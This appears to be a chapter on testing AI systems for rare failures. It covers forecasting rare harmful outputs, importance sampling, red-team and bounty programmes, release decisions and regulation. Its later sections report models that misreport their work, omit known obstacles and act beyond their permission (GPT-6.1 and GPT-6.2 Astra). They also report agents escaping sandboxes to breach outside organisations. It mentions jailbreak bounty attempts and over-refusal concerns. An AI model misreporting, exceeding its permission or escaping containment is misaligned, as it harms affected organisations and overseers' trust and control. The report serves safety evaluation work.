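The betting test looks for weaknesses in groups that make up at least a few percent of inputs. It does not help find a dangerous answer that appears once in a million requests. By the rule of three, ruling out such an answer directly would take about three million tests in which it never appears. Jones and colleagues try to forecast such answers from far fewer queries.

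A language model's replies to the same query vary by chance, so a query x has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, called its elicitation probability, p(x). Testers can estimate it by running the query many times. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, they can calculate the probability directly from the model in a single run. Two queries that have both produced only refusals can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion.

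The forecast depends on the highest of these probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches, so that Q(1,000) is roughly the highest probability to expect among 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score

s(n) = −ln(−ln Q(n))

and assume that for large n, the score follows a straight line

ln(1/n) = a × s(n) + b, or equivalently s(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

They assume this because, for many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail of this shape. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

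For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. These probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrinks to three quarters of its size when n grows tenfold. A straight line in the scores means that it keeps shrinking by the same factor:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
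| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5.4% |

The same line also gives the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. Developers can use this to forecast how often a query will reliably cause the behaviour. To forecast the chance of at least one bad output in n queries, Jones and colleagues calculate

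1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

which is the attempts formula with a different probability for each query. The result can be high even when every single probability is tiny. If each of 100,000 queries had a probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad output would be 63%.

### The accuracy of the forecasts

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used small samples of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger samples. The tested models included the now-old Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku.

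When results from 900 queries were used to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all combinations of sample sizes. The forecasting method fits a line to the highest scores, and its forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. A developer who relies on a forecast that is too low may release an unsafe model.

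The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error in forecasts for 10,000 queries from a factor of about 140 to about 19.

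The method's forecasts of the share of queries above a chosen level were off by an average factor of six or seven, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of 2,000 or more. The simpler method did much worse because a small error in the forecast probabilities can become a huge error in the number of queries above the level.

In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one sentence or keyword, but a model can express the same dangerous information in many other ways. To account for these, the researchers ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 replies per query and searching for a keyword anywhere in each reply. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. But sampling 100 replies to each of 1,000 queries costs as much as trying 100,000 different queries once each. The forecast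 is therefore most useful when developers can calculate probabilities directly, or when the deployment is far larger than anything they could test.

All these results assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. If the test queries are attacks from one program, the forecast applies to more attacks from that program, not to ordinary requests or to a person who changes tactics after each refusal. Developers could use a random sample of real requests instead, but they would need new forecasts as users changed. The researchers also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. A forecast for billions of queries would assume that the line stays straight well beyond that range.

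Testers can also use the forecasts to plan a search. Jones and colleagues compared two models that write attacks, a cheap one and a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much. Using the forecasts, they correctly chose the model that would find the more effective attack for the same money 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often the better choice. When the true difference was more than a factor of 100, the forecasts led to the right choice 79% of the time.

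### Reweighting dangerous cases

Testers who know how much more often a case appears in their test than in ordinary use can correct for the difference. This method is importance sampling. Let u(x) be the probability of case x in ordinary use and s(x) its probability in the test, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. After n test cases, the estimated failure rate in use is

(1/n) × [f(x₁) × u(x₁)/s(x₁) + … + f(xₙ) × u(xₙ)/s(xₙ)]

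Each failure counts for less if the testers made that kind of case more common, and for more if they made it rarer.

Suppose 1% of the clinic's messages describe chest pain, and the nurses want to know how often the model marks a probable heart attack as "can wait". They randomly select 500 chest-pain messages and 500 others, and find 50 such failures, all among the chest-pain messages. The failure rate in the sample is 5%. But chest-pain messages make up half the sample and only 1% of the clinic's messages, so each gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The estimated failure rate in ordinary use is therefore 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1%. An ordinary random test would need more than 50 times as many messages to measure this rate as precisely.

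The correction works less well if failures also occur where nobody expected them. Each of the other messages has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, so a single failure among them counts as much as 99 failures on chest pain and would raise the estimate from 0.1% to about 0.3%. If the nurses had tested only chest-pain messages, no weighting could have revealed failures on the rest.

With text, testers usually have to work with groups in this way. They can count how many messages mention chest pain, but nobody knows the probability that a patient will write one exact message. The calculation is easier in simulated driving, because the simulator moves the surrounding cars according to known probabilities.

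### Accelerated driving tests

Researchers at the University of Michigan developed this approach for self-driving cars, whose crashes are so rare that ordinary testing would take hundreds of millions of miles. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes a highway simulator built from recordings of ordinary drivers. Most of the simulated cars drive as people do. Once a second, the program rates every possible move by each nearby car, multiplying how often drivers make the move by the chance that it leads to a crash. It may then change what the highest-rated car does, for example by making it cut in.

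If a driver would cut in at a given moment once in 1,000 times and the simulator makes it happen half the time, a crash that follows gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If the simulator alters several moments, their weights are multiplied together. The program altered only about 1.5% of the surrounding cars' moves.

Without the weights, the results would greatly overstate the danger. One driving program crashed in 4.6% of tests, each 400 metres long, or about once every five miles. In simulated ordinary traffic, it crashed about once every 1.54 million miles, so the raw rate was almost 300,000 times too high. After reweighting, the estimated crash rate matched the one from the simulated traffic, as did the separate rates for each of five types of crash.

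To estimate this program's crash rate to within 30%, the researchers needed about 23,000 tests in altered traffic, compared with 141 million in ordinary traffic. For a second driving program, they needed about 87,000 instead of 44 million.

In a later study, the team put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The program controlling that traffic learned only from the dangerous moments in the driving data. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) says the miles required fell by 99.99%, which is a factor of 10,000, though the announcement's headline gives a factor of one thousand.

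Importance sampling becomes less reliable in long, complicated scenes. To guard against mistakes in its danger ratings, the 2021 program sometimes chose a move at its ordinary frequency. The researchers recommend doing this half the time, which keeps the weight for any one altered moment at 2 or below. These weights multiply, so the total stays small in a 400-metre test with one or two such moments, but in a city drive with 20 it could reach 2²⁰, or about a million. A few runs could then determine the whole estimate. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, warn that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in such scenes, and call the later method a significant step towards a solution. They also point out that safer cars are harder to improve because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

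As in adaptive stress testing, the result depends on how closely the simulator matches ordinary traffic. Researchers can check this where they have enough accident records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a simulated roundabout with 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real one.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What testers need | What they can conclude | What they still don't know |
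|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | Random cases from each suspected group, correct answers, and thresholds set in advance | At least one sufficiently large group scores too low, or this search did not settle on one | The overall failure rate, and what a stronger auditor would find |
| Tail forecast | Queries from the same source as the later ones, and the probability of a bad output for each | Roughly how high the risk will be in a much larger set of queries | The effect of new kinds of query or of attackers who adapt |
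| Importance sampling | The probability of each case, or kind of case, both in use and in the test | The failure rate in ordinary use, with a margin of error | Failures in cases the test never includes, and errors in the assumed probabilities |

A developer deciding whether to repair a model may need only the betting test, since one confirmed weak group is enough reason to act. A hospital choosing between a model and its nurses needs a failure rate. A company worried about a single catastrophic answer would learn little from an average. The tail forecast comes closest to estimating that risk, although its errors can be large.

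## Running a testing programme over years

If the clinic keeps testing for several years, someone must not only choose a method for each audit but also decide which failures to look for first, who should look for them, when to start another round and which results should stop a release. Microsoft, which has had an AI red team since 2018, explains in detail how it makes some of these decisions in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024.

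### Deciding which failures matter

Microsoft's team begins with the harm a product could do in use and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The same language model is much more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps people write stories. The team also skips attacks that require abilities the model lacks. For example, a small model that can't decode a particular kind of scrambled text can't follow harmful instructions written in it.

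The team imitates ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker forces the model to produce it. They add that most safety research assumes an attacker and overlooks accidents.

Developers can rank failures by multiplying how often each one happens by a weight for its severity. Suppose that in one month the clinic's model wrongly marks 300 routine messages as urgent and ten probable heart attacks as "can wait". If a false alarm has a weight of 1 and a missed heart attack a weight of 1,000, the totals are 300 and 10,000, and the heart attacks come first. With a weight of 20, the missed heart attacks would total only 200, and the developers would work on the false alarms first. Because the choice of weight can reverse the ranking, doctors should set it before anyone knows which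 failures are easy to repair.

For deliberate attacks, Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow computer security's goal of making an attack cost more than it is worth. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker pays c/p on average for one success. OpenAI's training against conflicting instructions lowered p from 1.5% to 0.4%, raising the average number of attempts per success from 67 to 250. At an illustrative $1 per attempt, an attack worth $100 would have been profitable before this training but not after it. The calculation is too optimistic if the first attacker publishes the method, because others can copy it for almost nothing.

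### Who tests

Microsoft's red team looks for weaknesses but leaves repairs to product teams and the standard safety benchmarks to other teams. It uses PyRIT, its own open-source program, to write variations of a prompt, run known attacks, score the replies and repeat prompts many times to estimate how often the model fails. In a test for gender bias, the team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss", produced 50 images per prompt and labelled them by hand. A sample of 50 can be off by about 14 percentage points, so it can reveal a strong bias but not a slight one.

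Bullwinkel and colleagues report that language models score replies for hate speech or explicit sexual content fairly well but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so the team brings in specialists for those subjects. It also needs testers who know other languages and cultures. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals and resistance to attacks carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used to train those behaviours. The team did not establish whether this holds for languages with much less training data.

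*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six public exercises and found that the choice of testers affected which risks received attention. Crowdworkers and visitors to live events had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stay with harms that were easy to produce. Specialists had fewer limits on time and computing power, and explored different risks in more depth. In two of the exercises, testing lasted six or seven months before release. A company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend blocking its product, while outsiders may recommend blocking it but usually have no power to enforce that recommendation.

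Outside testers don't always agree with the developer or with one another. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews the system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards) for two OpenAI models released in November 2026. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. In cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the most capable models, while the company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. These results can all be correct, since the evaluators used different tests, but a developer that hired only one of them would not have seen the disagreement.

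### Paying for finds

A bounty scheme pays outsiders for faults they report, so the organiser doesn't have to choose the testers in advance. Anthropic ran one to test filters designed to stop its model Claude from answering dangerous questions. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. But this version of the filters also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

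In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version of the system to the public for a week. Over an estimated 3,700 hours, 339 people took part, and four of them got through all eight levels, each with its own question. Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour of testing, though most participants received nothing. Both the system and the rules had changed since the first test, so the different result doesn't show that the second group was better. An unclaimed bounty is therefore evidence only about the version people attacked.

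The organiser must also say which findings qualify for a reward. Google's bounty programme for AI products, launched in October 2025, pays up to $30,000 for serious security faults, such as one that lets an attacker make an assistant change a victim's account. It doesn't pay people for persuading a model to produce forbidden text, and asks them to report this through the product's feedback button. Bounty hunters will therefore spend little time on such text, so another part of the testing programme has to cover it.

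### What starts another round

OpenAI's safety documents show that several events can lead to new tests or new results, most obviously the release of a major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of attacks, health advice, false statements and disobeyed restrictions, as well as cases that users had flagged and evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, an independent organisation.

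Smaller changes matter too. A month after that release, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate safety report for an update to two existing models. It again covers attacks, hidden instructions, health advice and deception of users. OpenAI (2026) also extended the Astra card when it built dots, a new set of always-on agents, on the same model.

The Astra card's change log also contains corrections to the tests. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because the evaluation had been misconfigured. On the same day it reported new Astra results on updated versions of some alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. With such a log, readers can check which scores can still be compared with a later model's.

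The clinic could write down in advance which events will trigger testing. It would run the regression suite after any change to the model's instructions, and search for new failures when it connects the model to a new tool, admits a new group of patients or learns of a serious error. A yearly search would catch gradual changes that these events don't reveal.

### One failure, from report to closed case

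Microsoft's red team found that an outdated component in a video-processing application could let an attacker use a specially made file to reach the system's internal resources. Microsoft records such findings in a standard form that lists the system, the person the testers imitated, the steps they took, the weakness and the possible harm. The product's developers updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, so another fault in it would do less damage. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report a retest, which a programme needs before it can close a case.

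At the clinic, a complete case might begin when a nurse notices that the model has marked a man's message "can wait". The man wrote that his mother's face had drooped on one side since lunch, which is a possible sign of a stroke. The nurse reports the failure, and a tester records the exact message, the model version and the date. Two other nurses label the message without seeing the model's answer, and both choose "urgent". A doctor gives the failure the highest severity, names a developer to repair it and sets a deadline. Until the failure is repaired, any message that mentions a drooping face goes straight to a nurse.

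The tester then writes 25 variants and has the nurses confirm them. The tester shows the developer five, which are enough to understand the fault, and keeps the other 20 hidden for the retest.

The developer trains a new version on other messages about strokes, and it gets all 20 hidden variants right. Even if they were a random sample of such messages, the failure rate could be as high as 14%, by the formula for clean tests. The doctor closes the case but therefore keeps the temporary rule until the model has also handled several hundred real messages about possible strokes. The original message goes into the regression suite, and a similar report would reopen the case.

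A deadline is important because a report alone may change nothing. Feffer and colleagues found that most of the published weaknesses they followed persisted. In a rare exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT and its terms of use after researchers showed that the system could reveal parts of its training data. The company made these changes only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after they had first told it about the problem.

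### Results that block a release

A serious test result doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds called High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model on 3 September.

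Later that month OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled its planned October release. The new model wrote better and could complete more difficult tasks without help. But according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

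Jain described the problem as a trade-off. A model that stops at every obstacle to ask for permission gets little done, and GPT-6.1 was less prone to this "laziness". OpenAI cancelled the release but hoped to reuse the underlying model for later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model described its work to users. In the system card passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1.

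| Model | Main result of concern | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical capability in cybersecurity | Released with stronger protections |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Less honest about its work and more likely to exceed its permission than GPT-6 Astra | Not released |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles | Released |

The later fault may have been much milder, but press accounts of the September decision include no scores or cut-off for comparing the two. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, so similar scores are weaker evidence that the models behave similarly in real use. Such scores, thezvi argues, suggest that OpenAI is losing ground.

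A developer can make its release decision easier to check by publishing the rule for it beforehand, and the rule must cover unclear evidence. Suppose the old version of an agent gives a misleading report in 20 of 500 test tasks (4%) and the new version in 30 of another 500 (6%). With a margin of two standard errors, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 4.8. The developer would release the new version under the rule "block the release if the model is clearly worse", but hold it back under the rule "release the model only if a rise of more than two points is unlikely". For a fault as serious as a missed heart attack, the second rule is safer, because a small or careless test then delays the release instead of allowing it.

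### When a test reaches real systems

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had run the models without their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky software. The Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had also interfered with their websites, though less extensively.

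Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had such incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the company had disclosed breaches of three organisations by its models during misconfigured evaluations.

On 20 September, OpenAI discovered that a model in training, which should have had no internet access, had reached an outside chatbot. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and had teams of its own agents look for ways out of the research environment. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI installed software patches, tightened network restrictions and reported the weaknesses to the makers of the affected software. It resumed training on 1 October.

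OpenAI now trains these models on stored copies of web pages instead of giving them live internet access, as The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI's search was large, and the company said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. The statement leaves open whether a more difficult route exists. Three weeks after training resumed, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

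Testers of AI agents remove a model's safeguards to measure the worst it could do, which also makes an escape from the sandbox more dangerous. Cutting off internet access makes the test safer but less realistic, and the model may more easily recognise that it is being tested. A reasonable approach is to test the sandbox before the model and allow internet access only in tests that need it. Someone outside the testing team should watch each run and have the authority to stop it.

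### Red teaming for show

Feffer and colleagues argue that when companies offer red teaming as an answer to every concern about AI, it comes close to "security theater", a show of safety that does little to protect anyone. All six exercises in their study found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only three led to published examples of the findings, and none led to a full account of the costs. Developers often didn't explain their fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked.

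The researchers also criticise the choice of targets. They sorted 104 papers by whether people would agree that the behaviour being tested is harmful. Of these, 69 dealt only with disputed harms, such as offensive language, which may be acceptable in a novel or a history lesson. Just 19 dealt only with harms that hardly anyone would defend, such as leaks of private data. Much of the work may therefore have gone into making models refuse some users' reasonable requests.

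Feffer and colleagues could use only what companies had made public, and they accept that more rigorous work may happen in private. They also studied only six exercises, all from the early years of the field. In all six, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, so the researchers want it to continue alongside audits and other evaluations.

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 is an exception to the pattern they found, and Reporter.gr calls it rare. It shows that internal tests can stop a release. However, OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and made the decision, so the case doesn't show what would happen if outsiders wanted to block a release and the company did not.

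One remedy is a standard for reports. Feffer and colleagues want each report to state at least the resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings and which other evaluations the model underwent. They also provide questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Testers should state beforehand how much risk is acceptable, and afterwards who is in charge of the repairs. Microsoft's account would only partly meet this standard. It describes five cases in detail but doesn't give the total number of faults, the share that developers repaired or the cost of the operations.

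Reports still depend on the company's honesty, so another remedy is to let outsiders see the work. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators can examine internal models and systems that outside testers would never reach. This arrangement would address more of the criticism if the evaluators could publish without the company's approval and someone else paid them. Even then, they could only advise against a release unless a law or contract gave them the power to stop it.

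### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this testing compulsory. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" have had to conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. It doesn't set a number of rounds or testers, so a company could in principle comply with a much weaker programme than a competitor's.

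A 2023 presidential order directed US federal agencies to develop guidelines for red teaming. Feffer and colleagues objected that the order's definition of red teaming left open who should test, what they should look for and how they should report their findings. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. NIST's guidance recommends adversarial testing but is voluntary. It includes a 2024 supplement on generative AI to NIST's general framework for managing AI risks.

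Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and whether they use outside evaluators, and to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It doesn't require an independent audit of their models. New York City lets employers use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. An employer that changes its tool the day after an audit could still use an untested version for months unless it also tests after each change.
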